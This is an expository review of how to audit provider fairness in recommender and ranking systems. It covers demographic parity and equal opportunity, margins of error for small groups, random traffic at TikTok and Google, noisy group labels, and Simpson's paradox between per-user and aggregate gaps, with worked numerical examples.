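Fairness rules for single lists make sense when each list determines an outcome. Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, give the example of a university that interviews the top four of eight applicants. Half the applicants are women, but sorting by score puts three men and one woman in the top four. If the university wants women's share of interviews to match their share of applications, it has to replace a man who scored 10 with a woman who scored 8. Because it interviews in ranked order, it may also want the proportion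 to hold at each point down the list. A woman who misses the interview gains nothing if other universities' lists favour women. The same is true of a recruiter's shortlist, but a musician left off one playlist may appear on the next.

If a rule fixes each group's share of the top places in every list, the groups also have the same shares across the whole system, as Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Random Isn't Always Fair*. With lists of equal length, a group that gets three places in every ten gets 30 per cent of all places. An outsider can check such a rule one list at a time, and a single violation shows that the system broke it.

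Demographic parity, however, does add up across lists. Suppose a system answers one request for jazz and one for heavy metal, with 20 relevant songs for each. The group made ten of the relevant jazz songs and two of the relevant metal songs, or 30 per cent of all relevant songs. The system gives the group three of the ten places in each list and chooses relevant songs wherever it can. The group has only two relevant metal songs, so its third place in that list goes to a song the listener doesn't want. Across both lists, the system shows five of the group's 12 relevant songs (42 per cent) and 14 of the others' 28 (50 per cent). Equal opportunity therefore fails, even though the group's quota equals its share of all relevant songs.

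A fixed share can also treat groups unequally because the system knows less about one of them. Rastogi and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, imagine a search for people eligible for a medical trial. Group A has 17 candidates with detailed test results, and group B has eight candidates with few results. Each group is expected to contain four eligible people, but the model can identify them confidently only in group A. Sharing the first four places by group size gives three to A and one to B. On average, this selects 2.6 of A's four eligible people (65 per cent) and 0.6 of B's four (15 per cent). The ranked group fairness test, with B as the protected group, fills the four places in the same way.

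Rastogi and Joachims propose a different rule for decisions that don't repeat. It fills the list from the top, at each place comparing the best remaining candidate from each group and adding the one who keeps the groups' expected rates closest together. The best candidate in A has a 0.9 probability of being eligible, and the best in B has 0.6. Adding the candidate from A would put A ahead by 0.9 ÷ 4, or 22.5 percentage points, and adding the one from B would put B ahead by 15, so the candidate from B comes first. After four places, the expected rates are 45 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B. The expected number of eligible people on the list is 3.0, compared with 3.2 under proportional shares.

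This seriously challenges the view that equal opportunity has meaning only over many recommendations, because the rule applies it, approximately, to one list. But the rates come from the model's predictions for all 25 candidates, including the 21 outside the top four, so nobody could calculate them from the four names. The predictions also have to be calibrated within each group. For example, about 60 per cent of the people in each group given a probability of 0.6 must be eligible, and checking that requires many people's outcomes. So an institution can build a single list to meet the rule, but nobody can tell from the list alone whether the institution succeeded.

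### Fairness gaps with margins of error

Auditors often compare a fairness gap with a fixed threshold, such as four-fifths. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that such thresholds treat a group of ten like a group of 10,000. They calculate an interval of plausible values for the gap and report a violation only if the interval excludes zero. For large groups they use a formula based on the normal distribution. If there are fewer than 30 cases of any outcome in either group, they instead simulate many possible values of the true rates that fit the data. They work mainly with demographic parity, but extend the large-sample result to other measures. (Dong and colleagues also put error bounds on their estimates for TikTok.)

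Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If 30 per cent of all people get a bad outcome, Ferrara and colleagues need at least six bad outcomes in a group of ten before they report a disadvantage. If 90 per cent get one, even a group in which everyone has a bad outcome must have at least 35 members, because 0.9^35 is about 0.025. That is half of the 5 per cent error rate, which is split because the test looks for gaps in both directions.

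Recommendation is an extreme case because even relevant items usually don't appear. In the Amazon data of Zhu and colleagues, 4 to 5 per cent of relevant items reached the top five. By the same arithmetic, at a rate of 5 per cent a group would need about 72 relevant items, none of them shown, before their absence counted as evidence. At 1 per cent it would need about 370.

*Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares audits of the same models under different numerical settings, such as arithmetic precision, and shows that verdicts near a threshold can be fragile. The audits passed or failed a model depending on whether a gap exceeded 0.05, and each gap had an interval calculated by resampling the records. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained 0.05 changed with the settings, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. The comparison was made after the fact and many of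 the verdicts share records, so the exact proportions matter less than the contrast. Some of the groups were tiny. One comparison of true positive rates, the quantity used in equal opportunity, had 43 hospital visits in one group and 31 in the other, and the 31 visits came from only 24 patients. Recommendation data can likewise include many lists from the same user, so an auditor should resample whole users, not single slots.

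*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds the margin of error into the measure by defining the "significant excess" of a gap as the distance from zero to the nearer end of its interval. If a gap in true positive rates is 0.15 and its interval runs from 0.02 to 0.28, the excess is 0.02. If the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.35, the excess is zero because the interval includes zero. This prevents false alarms about small groups, but it also favors platforms that examine only a few lists, since their intervals would be wide and they could easily get a perfect score of zero.

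*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) treats missing evidence as a separate result. Its procedure uses the size of the gap, the probability that the gap is large enough to matter, the width of its interval and the number of relevant cases in the group to recommend fixing the system, collecting more data, monitoring or doing nothing. In simulations, this reduced the loss from wrong decisions by 19.2 per cent compared with acting on the raw gap, though the reduction depends on the weights assigned to false alarms and missed bias. If a list of ten looks suspicious because it has no items from a group, the sensible recommendation would be to collect more data.

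## What do the lists leave out?

Collecting more lists reduces the margin of error, but even a complete archive of a platform's recommendations supplies only the numerators of the rates that equal opportunity compares. The denominators also include videos that the system never showed but viewers would have watched to the end, and no archive records those.

Demographic parity doesn't have this problem. Its denominator depends on how many items each group has made, so a platform only needs to track uploads, as Dong and colleagues point out in their study of TikTok.

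A common shortcut is to treat items without a recorded response as irrelevant. Taken literally, this means that only items the system has shown can count as relevant. The system has then shown every relevant item, so each group's rate is 100 per cent and every system passes the test. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem with their Amazon data because they tested new algorithms on purchases that customers had already made. But customers can only buy what they come across, so those purchases depended partly on what Amazon's own system had shown them.

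### Two datasets that agree on every recommendation

Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary datasets. Each covers 200,200 user-item pairs, split equally between two provider groups.

| User-item pairs | Dataset A, group 1 | Dataset A, group 2 | Dataset B, group 1 | Dataset B, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, relevant | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recommended, irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
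| Not recommended, relevant | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Not recommended, irrelevant | 100,000 | 100,000 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The recommendations are the same in both datasets, and all 200 are relevant, so nobody could use the lists to tell the datasets apart. Dataset A has no other relevant pairs, so both groups have a rate of 100 per cent. In dataset B, group 1 has another 100 relevant pairs that the system missed, so its rate is 50 per cent. The two datasets differ in 100 of the 200,000 pairs that the system did not recommend.

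To sum up unfairness in one number, Dong and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the groups' rates by their mean. They call the result the fairness penalty. It is 0 for dataset A. For dataset B, the rates of 0.5 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a mean of 0.75, so the penalty is 1/3. (The paper prints 2/3, but a later calculation in it with the same formula implies 1/3.)

The example generalises to any set of recommendations in which each group has at least one relevant item. If all the unseen pairs are irrelevant, every group's rate is 100 per cent and the system is perfectly fair. If they are all relevant and belong to group 1, that group's rate falls to 1 ÷ (1 + α), where α is the number of unseen pairs per relevant item recommended from group 1, while the other groups' rates stay at 100 per cent.

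A method that uses only the recommendations has to give the same answer in both cases, so its error in one of them is at least half the difference between the two penalties, which is 1/6 for datasets A and B. Statisticians call such a quantity "not identifiable" from the data, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

### Can a model predict the missing responses?

The theorem allows the unseen items to be anything, which is unrealistic. If a listener likes nearly every song by a band, the band's next song is probably relevant too. So one might train a model on the recorded responses to predict the missing ones.

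Dong and colleagues reply that nobody could tell whether the predictions were good enough. One model might predict the unseen pairs in dataset A, and another might predict those in dataset B. Both would be right about all 200 recommended pairs, so they would do equally well in any test on recorded responses. Success in such a test is also weak evidence of accuracy on the rest of the catalogue, because the system picked the recommended items for their high scores. If the auditor uses the recommender's own scores, the argument becomes circular, because an item that the recommender wrongly scores as irrelevant wouldn't appear in the lists and the audit wouldn't count it as missing.

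A model would be useful if the platform knew how often the model was wrong across the whole catalogue. But to find that out, the platform needs responses to items that the system would not have chosen, and it can use those responses to estimate the rates directly, without the model. It would also have to keep collecting new responses, because tastes and catalogues change.

The theorem applies less strongly to systems that randomise. Under Plackett–Luce sampling, every item has some chance of appearing, so the ordinary lists already include a few items that a deterministic system would have left out. An auditor who knows each item's chance can weight the response to it by one divided by that chance. But an item with a one-in-a-million chance would get a weight of one million on the rare occasion when it appeared, which would make the estimate unstable. Dong and colleagues consider such weights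 but prefer to draw items uniformly, because exact weights are hard to track on a large platform.

### Random traffic

Their remedy is to show some users items that the recommender did not choose. The system runs this experiment on a random sample of requests, typically fewer than one in a thousand. For each sampled request, it draws items uniformly at random from the whole pool, regardless of their scores, and inserts them into the user's recommendations. The users' responses show how often each group's items are relevant when no algorithm has selected them.

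Sometimes the draw picks a video the user has already seen. The system then copies the user's earlier response into the random data instead of showing the video again. Without that step, the random sample would lack many of the items that the recommender had correctly identified as relevant.

Let R = 1 mean that the ordinary system recommends an item to a user, Y = 1 that the item is relevant, and S = k that its provider belongs to group k. The platform wants to know the probability of R = 1 given Y = 1 and S = k, and Bayes' theorem turns this around:

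Pr(R = 1 | Y = 1, S = k) = Pr(Y = 1, S = k | R = 1) × Pr(R = 1) ÷ Pr(Y = 1, S = k).

The first factor on the right is the share of ordinary recommendations that are relevant and come from group k. Its estimate, Q, comes from the ordinary logs alone. The divisor is the same share among all user-item pairs, and its estimate, P, comes from random traffic. The remaining factor, Pr(R = 1), is the chance that the system recommends a randomly chosen item to a randomly chosen user. It is very hard to measure on a large platform, but it is the same for every group, so leaving it out multiplies all the rates by the same constant and doesn't affect the comparison. The estimate for each group is therefore Q ÷ P.

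In one of the simulations by Dong and colleagues, a relevant item from group 1 is twice as likely to reach a user as one from group 2, although group 2 looks much better off from the lists alone. Relevant items from group 1 make up 10 per cent of the ordinary recommendations, and relevant items from group 2 make up 25 per cent. In the random traffic the shares are 1 and 5 per cent, so group 2 has five times as many relevant items to offer. Dividing each group's first share by its second gives estimates of 10 ÷ 1 = 10 for group 1 and 25 ÷ 5 = 5 for group 2. The estimates give only the ratio between the two rates, so the actual rates could be 10 and 5 per cent or a hundred times lower.

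Responses also depend on where an item appears. *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, a paper from LinkedIn, assumes that a lower position reduces the chance of a positive response by the same proportion for every item. If that is right, putting the random items in worse positions doesn't bias the comparison, because P falls by the same factor in every group and the factor cancels. But if users are quicker to skip one group's items far down the list, the factor doesn't cancel and the comparison is biased.

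### How large must the random sample be?

To estimate P with a relative error of at most ε, except with a probability of δ, Dong and colleagues show that it is enough to have

3 × ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (p × ε²)

random rows, where p is the true share. For an error of 10 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of exceeding it, this comes to about 111,000 rows if p is 1 per cent and 11 million if p is one in 10,000. For the fairness penalty across K groups, the number of rows in each sample grows in proportion to K² × log(K ÷ δ) ÷ ε², provided that no group's share of relevant pairs is close to zero. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rows, and so, roughly, does doubling the number of groups.

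These figures are cautious upper limits, and the confidence intervals are more informative. If the ordinary sample has n rows and the random sample has m, the squared relative standard error of Q ÷ P is approximately

(1 − Q) ÷ (Q × n) + (1 − P) ÷ (P × m).

In the simulated example, with 150,000 rows in each sample, group 1's estimate has a relative standard error of 2.7 per cent. More than 90 per cent of the variance comes from the random sample, which contains only 1,500 relevant rows from group 1, compared with 15,000 in the ordinary sample. The platform could add millions of ordinary rows without making the estimate much more precise.

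Dong and colleagues use the delta method to get from the groups' estimates to the penalty. It approximates a formula with a straight line near the estimated values and requires one pass through the data. The usual alternative, the bootstrap, repeats the whole calculation on resampled data. In their comparison, 100 repetitions gave similar intervals.

The straight-line approximation fails when the groups' true rates are equal. Because the penalty can't be negative, random error pushes the estimate above zero and makes a perfectly fair system appear slightly unfair. Dong and colleagues also calculate how far each group lies above or below the mean. That figure can be positive or negative, so it is safer to use when the gap is small.

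### The results for TikTok in Japan

Dong and colleagues sampled TikTok's logs for Japan between 18 April and 1 May 2024. They drew 150,000 rows a day from the ordinary recommendations, or 2.1 million in total, and 150,000 from each week of random traffic. Each row records one video recommended to one user. Because the ordinary rows are a random sample from a very large log, few of them come from the same session, so correlation within lists is a much smaller problem here than in an audit of saved lists.

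A video counted as relevant if the user liked it, shared it, downloaded it, finished it, watched it for a long time or started following its creator. This test is generous because a viewer can finish a ten-second clip without enjoying it. If one group tends to make shorter clips, more of its videos will count as relevant in both samples, and it is hard to predict whether this would raise or lower the ratio.

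The study compared creators aged 18 to 24 with all others. Its benchmark was the four-fifths rule, under which one group's rate should be at least 80 per cent of the other's. Rates of 0.8 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a mean of 0.9, so the rule allows a penalty of up to 0.1/0.9, or 11.1 per cent.

The estimated penalty was significantly below the 11.1 per cent limit on every day except 25 April, when it was higher than usual but did not significantly exceed the limit. Dong and colleagues suggest that TikTok may have been testing new recommendation strategies that day. The young adults had the advantage.

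Dong and colleagues then simulated changes to the system by resampling the ordinary log. When they gave videos by the other creators 1.25 times the weight, the penalty fell. When they doubled that weight, the advantage passed to the other creators and the penalty rose above its original level. It also rose when they doubled the weight of the young adults' videos.

The first of these simulations helps to estimate the gap. If a relevant video by a young adult was r times as likely to be recommended as one by another creator, the new weights change this ratio to r ÷ 1.25. That is closer to equality only if r is greater than √1.25, or about 1.12. A penalty below 11.1 per cent means that r is less than 1.25. On days when both conditions held, young adults' relevant videos were between 12 and 25 per cent more likely to be recommended. The system passed the four-fifths test even though creators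 might well care about a gap of this size.

Three of the four authors worked at TikTok, the company they were measuring, and the fourth worked at the research arm of its parent, ByteDance. They chose the country, the fortnight, the groups and the test of relevance. Dong and colleagues presented the study as a poster at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. They also published the dataset, so anyone can recalculate the penalty. But age is the only attribute of creators in the data, so outsiders can't compare men with women or small creators with large ones. They also can't check the sample against the full logs.

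### An earlier experiment at Google

A team at Google had used randomised recommendations to measure fairness to providers before Dong and colleagues, who believe they were the first to stress that fairness data for recommenders have to include random traffic. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) experimented on a small percentage of requests to a large recommender. For each request, they picked two items at random and showed them in positions two and three, in random order. A user's click on one of them showed a preference that did not depend on how the system had ranked the pair. They could then check how often the ranking model scored the clicked item higher, and whether it did so equally often for both provider groups.

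Beutel and colleagues separate comparisons within a group from comparisons between groups, and one of their examples, with three items from group A and three from group B, shows why. On one request, the system ranks the items A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3, and the user clicks A1. On another, it ranks them A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3, and the user clicks B1. Both times, the clicked item ranks above two of the other five. But A1 ranks above two of the three items from group B, whereas B1 ranks below every item from group A. On Google's system, the accuracy of comparisons between groups differed significantly by the clicked item's group. Adding a fairness term to the model's training narrowed the gap significantly.

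The random pairs came from the candidate set, so the experiment couldn't detect relevant items that the system's first stage had missed. Suppose the candidate sets contain 10 per cent of group A's relevant items and 5 per cent of group B's, and the second stage shows half of those from each group. The second stage treats the groups equally, but a relevant item from group A is twice as likely to reach a user.

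TikTok's random traffic covers both stages because it draws from the whole pool. Dong and colleagues add that a platform can insert items drawn from the candidate set. If the platform calculates Q from these items instead of the ordinary recommendations, Q measures only the first stage.

### What does random traffic cost users?

A random item is usually a worse recommendation than the one it replaces, so a platform has to give up some relevance to measure more accurately. At TikTok, a very small share of random traffic seems to have done no harm. When the platform raised the share from zero to 0.02 per cent, users' daily time on the app rose by a statistically significant amount. Dong and colleagues suggest that random videos can reveal interests that the model could not have learned from a user's history.

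If the 0.02 per cent refers to videos, someone who watches 200 a day would see a random one about every 25 days. The result doesn't show what showing more random videos would do. More time on the app is also a doubtful measure of benefit to the user.

A platform needs more random recommendations when relevant items are rarer. If an online bookshop's customers would buy one in 100,000 randomly chosen books, the shop would have to make 150 million random recommendations to collect 1,500 relevant responses, as in the simulated example. Small provider groups cause the same difficulty on any platform, because P includes only relevant items from the group in question. Drawing from the candidate set, as Google did, would spare users most of the unsuitable items but would leave the first stage unchecked.

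Platforms can reduce the burden at any one time by collecting random data over a longer period. They can also reuse the data when they test several versions of a recommender at once, as companies routinely do. Each version needs its own Q, but one sample of random traffic can supply P for all of them.

### When the provider's group is unknown

Random traffic recovers missing information about relevance, but the platform also has to know which group each provider belongs to. It may never have asked providers about their gender or ethnicity, and paying people to research this is expensive. In some fields the law forbids asking. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for instance, bars lenders from asking applicants about their race or religion.

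The formula for Q ÷ P uses the provider's group only for relevant rows, which reduces the number of labels needed. In the simulated example, relevant rows make up 6 per cent of the random sample and 35 per cent of the ordinary sample.

Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, reduce the work further by labelling only a sample of items. They use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool of survey statistics, which divides each labelled item's contribution by its chance of being sampled. An item with a 25 per cent chance counts four times, to make up for similar items that nobody labelled. The chances can differ between items, so they label more items near the top of the lists, where exposure is greatest.

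They tested the method on 800 simulated ranking systems with labels for 10 per cent of the items. For each of several fairness measures, they ranked the systems by their estimated scores and compared that order with the true one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The method scored between 0.80 and 0.84, while deleting the unlabelled items and moving the rest up scored only 0.56 to 0.60. For exposure, concentrating the labels near the top also worked better than spreading them evenly (0.83 against 0.71). The fairness measures compare how much of the list or of the exposure each group gets, and the experiments assumed that all the relevance labels were known. To test equal opportunity, the method would therefore have to be combined with something like random traffic.

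### Guessing the provider's group

Software can guess a provider's group more cheaply, for example from a surname and address. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) shows that wrong guesses can completely hide an imbalance. In its example, a recruiting tool ranks Bob first, then Charles, Alicia and Clair, so both men are above both women. If the software takes Charles for a woman and Clair for a man, the order becomes man, woman, woman, man. A man is then above a woman in two of the four mixed pairs and below in the other two, so the ranking seems perfectly balanced.

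They also prove an impossibility theorem much like the one for unseen items. In one imaginary population, scores have nothing to do with gender, but the software labels everyone in the upper half of the scores as a woman. In another, every woman scores higher than every man, and the software makes no mistakes. The scores and guessed labels are the same in both populations, so without further assumptions, no analysis of them can distinguish the first ranking, which is perfectly fair, from the second, which is as unfair as possible.

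Ghazimatin and colleagues identify two assumptions, either of which allows the true gap to be recovered. The first is that, within each true group, the software's mistakes in guessing gender are unrelated to the scores. The second is that gender affects the scores only through the guessed label, as it would if the ranking system relied on that label. Under either assumption, the true gap in how often each group ranks above the other is a constant times the measured gap.

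The two assumptions can lead to quite different corrections. Suppose the groups are equally large, the software labels 90 per cent of each correctly, and the measured gap is 0.40. Under the first assumption, the wrong labels have mixed the groups and hidden part of the gap, so the auditor divides by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and gets a true gap of 0.50. Under the second, the gap lies between the guessed groups, which match the true groups only imperfectly, so the auditor multiplies by 0.8 and gets 0.32. An auditor who doesn't know why the scores differ can't choose between the two corrections, even if they know the software's error rate exactly.

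Using guessed labels to correct unfair rankings is also risky. In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) ran simulations and three case studies. They advised developers not to use inferred demographics in fair ranking algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate, because the resulting rankings can be unfair.

The corrections by Ghazimatin and colleagues apply to measures of the demographic parity type, which ignore relevance. For equal opportunity, errors about who made an item can combine with errors about which items should count. Prost, Awasthi and colleagues study the second kind of error in *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a program that detects toxic comments treats demographic groups alike on one topic, but must use another program to guess which comments are about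 that topic. They derive limits on the resulting error in measures such as demographic parity and equal opportunity. The limits depend on how accurate the guesses are and how the mistakes correlate with the toxicity scores, so the auditor still needs a sample of comments with correct labels.

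## Can every user's list look fair while the whole is unfair?

Even a platform that knows which items are relevant and who made them has to decide how to compare provider groups. It can compare them for each user and average the results, or pool all users and compare the groups once, and these two methods can give opposite answers.

Suppose a music app recommends songs by two groups of providers, Blue and Orange. The app predicts active listeners' tastes well and puts most of the songs they would want near the top of their lists. It predicts casual listeners' tastes less well, so the songs they would want often end up further down. A relevant case is a pair of a listener and a song that the listener would want.

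| Group | Average exposure, active listeners | Average exposure, casual listeners | Share of relevant cases with active listeners | Average exposure, all listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.9 | 0.4 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Orange | 0.8 | 0.3 | 80% | 0.70 |

Blue's overall figure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50, and Orange's is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. Orange trails by 0.1 with both kinds of listener but leads by 0.2 overall, because most listeners who want Orange's songs are ones the app serves well. An auditor would report a bias against Orange after comparing the groups list by list, but a bias against Blue after seeing only the totals.

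Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Prost, Packer and colleagues at Google showed in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (2022) that it affects recommenders too. They cite the classic case of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men had the higher admission rate overall but women had a slight advantage within departments. This happened because men tended to apply to departments that admitted a larger share of their applicants.

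### The per-user gap and the aggregate gap

For each user u, Prost and colleagues define

gap(u) = average exposure of group 1's relevant items − average exposure of group 0's relevant items.

The per-user gap is the average of gap(u) over all users. The aggregate gap is the same difference calculated once, over all relevant cases in the system. A "user" means a single request, so a person counts again at every visit. Researchers had used both approaches without noticing the conflict. For example, Singh and Joachims compare items within a request, while Beutel and colleagues pool requests.

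If both places in a list count equally, group A's rate minus group B's under System 1 is −67 percentage points for Ana, −17 for Ben and −50 for Chloe. The per-user gap is therefore −44 points and the aggregate gap is −37.5, so group A is at a disadvantage on both measures. Under System 2 the differences are +67, −17 and −50. They average exactly zero, and the aggregate gap is also zero, although none of the three lists treats the groups equally. A per-user gap of zero does not guarantee that individual lists are fair, because differences in opposite directions cancel.

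### Where the difference comes from

Prost and colleagues prove a formula that connects the two gaps. Let C0(u) and C1(u) be the numbers of items from each group that are relevant to user u. Let N(u) be the share of the catalogue that is irrelevant to that user, and let performance(u) be the average exposure of relevant items minus that of irrelevant ones. Then

aggregate gap = Σ_u Z × [C0(u) × C1(u) ÷ (C0(u) + C1(u))] × gap(u)
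+ Σ_u [C1(u) ÷ ΣC1 − C0(u) ÷ ΣC0] × N(u) × performance(u),

where ΣC0 and ΣC1 are the groups' total numbers of relevant cases and Z = 1 ÷ ΣC0 + 1 ÷ ΣC1.

The top line adds up the differences within lists. It gives the most weight to users who have many relevant items from both groups, and none to users who have relevant items from only one. The bottom line measures the effect of each group's audience. Its bracket is this user's share of group 1's relevant cases minus their share of group 0's. If group 1's cases are concentrated on users for whom the system performs well, the bottom line is positive.

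The proof starts from a user's total exposure, which is split between relevant and irrelevant items. The average exposure of the user's relevant items therefore equals a constant plus N(u) × performance(u). One group's items lie above that average and the other's below it, depending on gap(u). Averaging over each group's cases and subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the formula. The constant cancels only if every user has the same total exposure, so the formula needs an extra term if active users also scroll further.

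In the music app example, an active listener wants eight Orange songs and two Blue ones, and a casual listener wants two Orange songs and eight Blue ones. The differences within lists contribute −0.064 to Orange's lead, and the difference in audience contributes +0.264, for a total of 0.20. If both groups' relevant cases were spread over the listeners in the same proportions, the audience contribution would be zero. The aggregate gap would then be a weighted average of the differences within lists, and a reversal like this one would be impossible.

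Prost and colleagues use "competition" to mean the number of relevant items a user has. Because of competition, the whole can be unfair even when every list is fair and there is no bias or prediction error. Suppose that each list has one place. Xavier wants nine Orange songs and one Blue song, and Yasmin wants one of each. The system picks one of each listener's relevant songs at random, so each of Xavier's songs has a 10 per cent chance and each of Yasmin's has a 50 per cent chance. Neither list favours a group. But across both listeners, Orange songs are relevant ten times, with an average chance of (9 × 0.1 + 0.5) ÷ 10 = 14 per cent, while Blue songs are relevant twice, with an average chance of 30 per cent.

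The system could equalise these rates by giving both Orange's and Blue's relevant cases an average chance of one in six. Orange would then need an average of 1.67 of the two places, but fair draws give it only 1.4, so the system would have to favour an Orange song over an equally relevant Blue one for at least one listener. Alternatively, it could cut the chance of each song relevant to Yasmin to 10 per cent, but then she would get an unwanted song 80 per cent of the time. The system therefore cannot always combine equal treatment within lists with equal rates across the system without filling some places with unwanted songs.

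The example also shows that "performance" is a misleading name. The system always finds a relevant song, but its performance is 0.1 for Xavier and 0.5 for Yasmin, because Xavier's ten songs share one place. An auditor who finds low performance for a group's audience has to check whether the system ranks badly for those users or has too many good items for the places available.

### Estimating the per-user gap from one response per user

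The aggregate gap is easier to measure than the per-user gap. In random traffic, a user usually sees one random item at a time, and pooling the items that turn out to be relevant is enough to compare the groups. Measuring the per-user gap requires at least two relevant items for the same request, one from each group, and a real platform rarely observes both.

Prost and colleagues get around this by making the two groups' audiences alike. They choose user characteristics, such as activity, country or time of day, and count how each group's relevant cases are distributed over them. They then weight each case by the share its kind of user should have in the group, divided by the share that kind of user actually has.

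In the music app, suppose active and casual listeners should each count for half. Orange's cases with active listeners get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and those with casual listeners get 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. Blue's weights are the other way round. The weighted averages are 0.55 for Orange and 0.65 for Blue, which recovers the true per-user gap of 0.1. Weighting also increases the margin of error, because a few cases now count heavily. Here, 100 weighted cases provide about as much evidence as 64 unweighted ones.

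When there are too many characteristics to count every combination, a model can predict how likely each group's items are to be relevant to each kind of user. This reintroduces some of the problems with predicted relevance, but the model only has to balance the audiences, not estimate every item's relevance.

Prost and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender where they knew every item's relevance. They added a constant bonus to the scores of one group's items, then varied the noise in the scores, which changed the performance, and how similar that group's items were to one another, which changed the competition. Over 160 simulations, the aggregate gap differed from the true per-user gap by 4.0 percentage points on average, while the weighted estimate differed by 0.9 points.

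This is good evidence that the method works when the platform has the right user characteristics. In the simulation, the model received the exact characteristics that determined what each user would like. A real platform has to guess which ones matter, and if it leaves out an important one, part of the difference in audience stays in the estimate.

The team also studied a real recommender that, on a subset of requests, moved a randomly picked item high up the list. They kept for analysis the items that users clicked and were satisfied with, and estimated each item's usual exposure from its position before the move. Relevant items from one provider group had lower exposure overall, but higher exposure once the team controlled for characteristics such as users' past behaviour.

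The sign therefore reversed in a working system as well as in constructed examples. However, Prost and colleagues withheld the absolute exposure figures as sensitive, and they did not identify the groups or list all the characteristics they used. Outsiders can't check whether a different choice of characteristics would reverse the sign again.

### When random order makes exposure less equal

Fair lists can also produce an unequal result overall because of how the system chooses candidates. Bower and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, give an example with ten users and ten producers, A to J. For each user, the first stage selects four producers as candidates, and the user looks only at the one ranked first.

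| User | Candidates, best match first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, J |
| 2 | B, C, D, J |
| 3 | C, D, E, J |
| 4 | D, E, F, J |
| 5 | E, F, G, J |
| 6 | F, G, H, J |
| 7 | G, H, I, J |
| 8 | H, I, J, A |
| 9 | I, J, A, B |
| 10 | J, A, B, C |

If the system sorts by relevance, every producer comes first once. If it shuffles the candidates, each has a one in four chance of coming first, which looks fair in any one list. But J is a candidate for all ten users and can expect 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 impressions. Producers A, B and C are each candidates for four users and can still expect one impression, while D to I are each candidates for three and drop to 0.75.

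This can happen in practice because platforms fill short candidate sets with popular items. These items may suit few of the users who receive them, so sorting keeps them at the bottom of the list, whereas shuffling can move them up.

Whether shuffling violates equal opportunity depends on which producers are relevant to which users. If each candidate set contains exactly the producers relevant to that user, shuffling satisfies equal opportunity, since J reaches a quarter of its ten relevant users and A reaches a quarter of its four. Sorting violates it, because J reaches a tenth of its relevant users and D reaches a third. But if all ten producers are relevant to all ten users, sorting gives each producer a rate of 10 per cent, while shuffling gives J 25 per cent and D 7.5 per cent. The first stage is then at fault, because it left D out of seven candidate sets where it belonged. A per-user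 gap calculated only from the candidates would not include this omission.

Bower and colleagues correct the imbalance with a version of Plackett–Luce sampling in which an item's chance at each draw is proportional to

α × exp(β × r) + 1 ÷ (W + α),

where r is the item's relevance score, W is the number of candidate sets it appears in, and α and β are settings. When α is large and β is positive, relevance dominates and the order approaches ordinary sorting. As α and β approach zero, the weight becomes 1 ÷ W, so the system favours items that are rarely candidates. In the example, weights of 1 ÷ W would reduce J's expected impressions from 2.5 to 1.01, and the other producers would get between 0.91 and 1.12.

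They tested this on artificial data with 2,000 users and 1,000 items, ten of which appeared often in the candidate sets despite low relevance. They measured inequality as the share of viewed recommendations that went to the top 1 per cent of items. Plain shuffling gave these items more than 20 per cent, and ordinary Plackett–Luce sampling could not get their share below 6 per cent. The corrected version reduced it to 2 per cent. On data about German loan applicants, with the same kind of imbalance built in, the corrected version got the share below 3 per cent, while no other method got it below 12 per cent.

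These results concern equality of exposure, which is closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity. The correction lowers the weight of every item that is often a candidate, whether the platform used it as filler or many people want it. It also can't help an item that the first stage never selects. Bower and colleagues add that a platform has to estimate W from past data, and that exactly equal exposure is generally impossible. If a user sees k items and k + 1 of that user's candidates are in no other user's candidate set, at least one of them gets no exposure.

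### Which gap answers which complaint?

Providers can mean different things when they say that a recommender treats them unfairly, and each complaint calls for its own measure.

| Complaint | What to measure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| For the same listener, our songs rank below equally relevant songs by the other group | Per-user gap | Correct the scores |
| People who would want our songs are less likely to see them | Aggregate gap | Depends on the cause |
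| The app is bad at finding what our audience wants | Ranking errors for those users | Learn more about those users |
| Our audience has more good songs than its lists can hold | Competition | Show more items, or accept the difference |
| One provider turns up everywhere | Total exposure and number of candidate sets | Change how the first stage selects |

The best argument for comparing items within a request is that they compete there. If all the scores for one request are too high by the same amount, the order stays the same and nobody loses exposure. Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* that errors relative to the other items in a list usually matter more to providers than absolute errors.

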